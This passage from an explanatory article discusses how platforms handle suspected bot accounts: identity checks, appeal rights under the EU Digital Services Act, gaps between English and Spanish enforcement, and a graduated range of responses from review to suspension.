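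A fair test therefore needs an alternative that doesn't use a camera or fingerprint. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* explains that the company compares a selfie with the user's profile photos. If the faces don't match, or the user declines facial recognition, a person may review the selfie or an identity document, or Meta may ask for another form of proof. These alternatives help people the software fails to recognise, but some require users to reveal even more about themselves.

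### Reasons and appeals under EU law

Users in the European Union have legal rights when a platform restricts their account. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, sets out several stages of recourse:

1. The platform must give the user a clear statement of reasons. It must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the user is said to have broken, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge the decision.
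2. The user can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not rely on automated tools alone.
3. The user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Its decisions are not binding, but the platform must engage with it in good faith.
4. The user can go to court at any point.

The duty to give reasons applies to suspensions and also to hiding someone's posts or showing them to fewer people, so an EU user in the same position as the X subscriber on Reddit should get an explanation. A lock that lasts until someone passes a liveness check probably also counts as a restriction. An appeal handled entirely by AI, with no qualified person supervising it, would not satisfy the second stage.

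Platforms do not have to give reasons for restricting "deceptive high-volume commercial content", an exception that covers much of what spam bots post. If a detector mistakes a shopkeeper for a spam bot, the platform may believe that the exception applies. The shopkeeper would then have to challenge the mistake without an explanation. Platforms run by small companies are also generally exempt from the complaint and dispute rules.

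The DSA could also help answer the question of enforcement in Spanish, because the largest platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is for each official EU language. These figures are useful for bot detection only if a platform reports bot detection separately from its other automated moderation. The choice of indicator also matters. If a platform uses the share of decisions overturned on appeal, for example, moderation in a language whose speakers rarely appeal will look more accurate than it is.

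Most Spanish speakers live outside the EU. If the same detector flags a user in Madrid and a user in Mexico City for the same behaviour, the first can rely on these EU rules, but the second may have only the platform's own appeal form. Ng and colleagues point out that platforms also adapt their moderation to each country's laws and rarely tell users how. Differences in enforcement between English and Spanish could therefore be partly due to differences between countries.

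### A graduated response

A bot score alone is weak grounds for suspending someone. Platforms can limit the harm from mistakes by choosing a response that suits both the strength of the evidence and the damage the account is doing.

| Response | When to use it | Cost to a wrongly flagged person |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The evidence is uncertain, or a mistake would affect many people | Little, if the account keeps working in the meantime |
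| Label | The owner or a reviewer has confirmed that a permitted account is automated | Readers may dismiss the person's posts |
| Challenge | The bot score is high, but nobody has checked the account | A short delay, or a lockout if the person can't complete the test |
| Limit | The account is causing harm quickly, for example by sending hundreds of replies an hour | Fewer people see their posts until a reviewer lifts the limit |
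| Suspend | A reviewer has found strong evidence of a serious breach | Loss of the account and its contacts |

Platforms need not take every account through these steps in order. An earthquake-alert bot needs only a label, even if the platform is certain that software runs it. A suspected bot that sends scam links may need an immediate limit while a reviewer looks at it. If the reviewer finds that a person is sending the links by hand, the platform can still suspend the account for fraud.

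In the earlier example, a detector wrongly flags 380 people who post in English and 760 who post in Spanish. If the platform suspends every flagged account, all of those people lose access. If it instead challenges them to prove they are human, and 2% cannot complete the test or find an alternative, about 8 English speakers and 15 Spanish speakers are locked out. The challenge prevents nearly all the lockouts, but Spanish speakers still face it twice as often and are about twice as likely to lose access.

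The challenge also lets some bots through. If the detector catches 430 bots in each language and the operators of 20% of them pass the test, 86 bots per language stay active. The platform can keep watching those accounts and limit any that start to cause harm. It can also calculate a separate cut-off for each response in the same way, since asking someone to wave at a camera harms them much less than deleting their account.

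Ng and colleagues recommend warning users before removing them, so they can change their behaviour. A useful warning would name the behaviour, such as sending many similar replies, and tell the user how to object. Platforms have a reason to be vague, because bot operators can use details to avoid detection. Ng and colleagues suggest explaining general patterns without revealing which features matter most. A general explanation would rarely satisfy someone who wants to know exactly why the detector flagged them, so appeal reviewers should be able to see the full evidence.

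Reviewers also need to understand the language of the posts, or they may repeat the detector's mistake. They should know which partly automated accounts are allowed, such as those of people who schedule posts. Appeals reveal some errors, but only those affecting people who know how to appeal and think it worth the effort. To find other errors, a platform could have native speakers check a random sample of flagged accounts in each language every month and restore those flagged by mistake, without waiting for their owners to complain.
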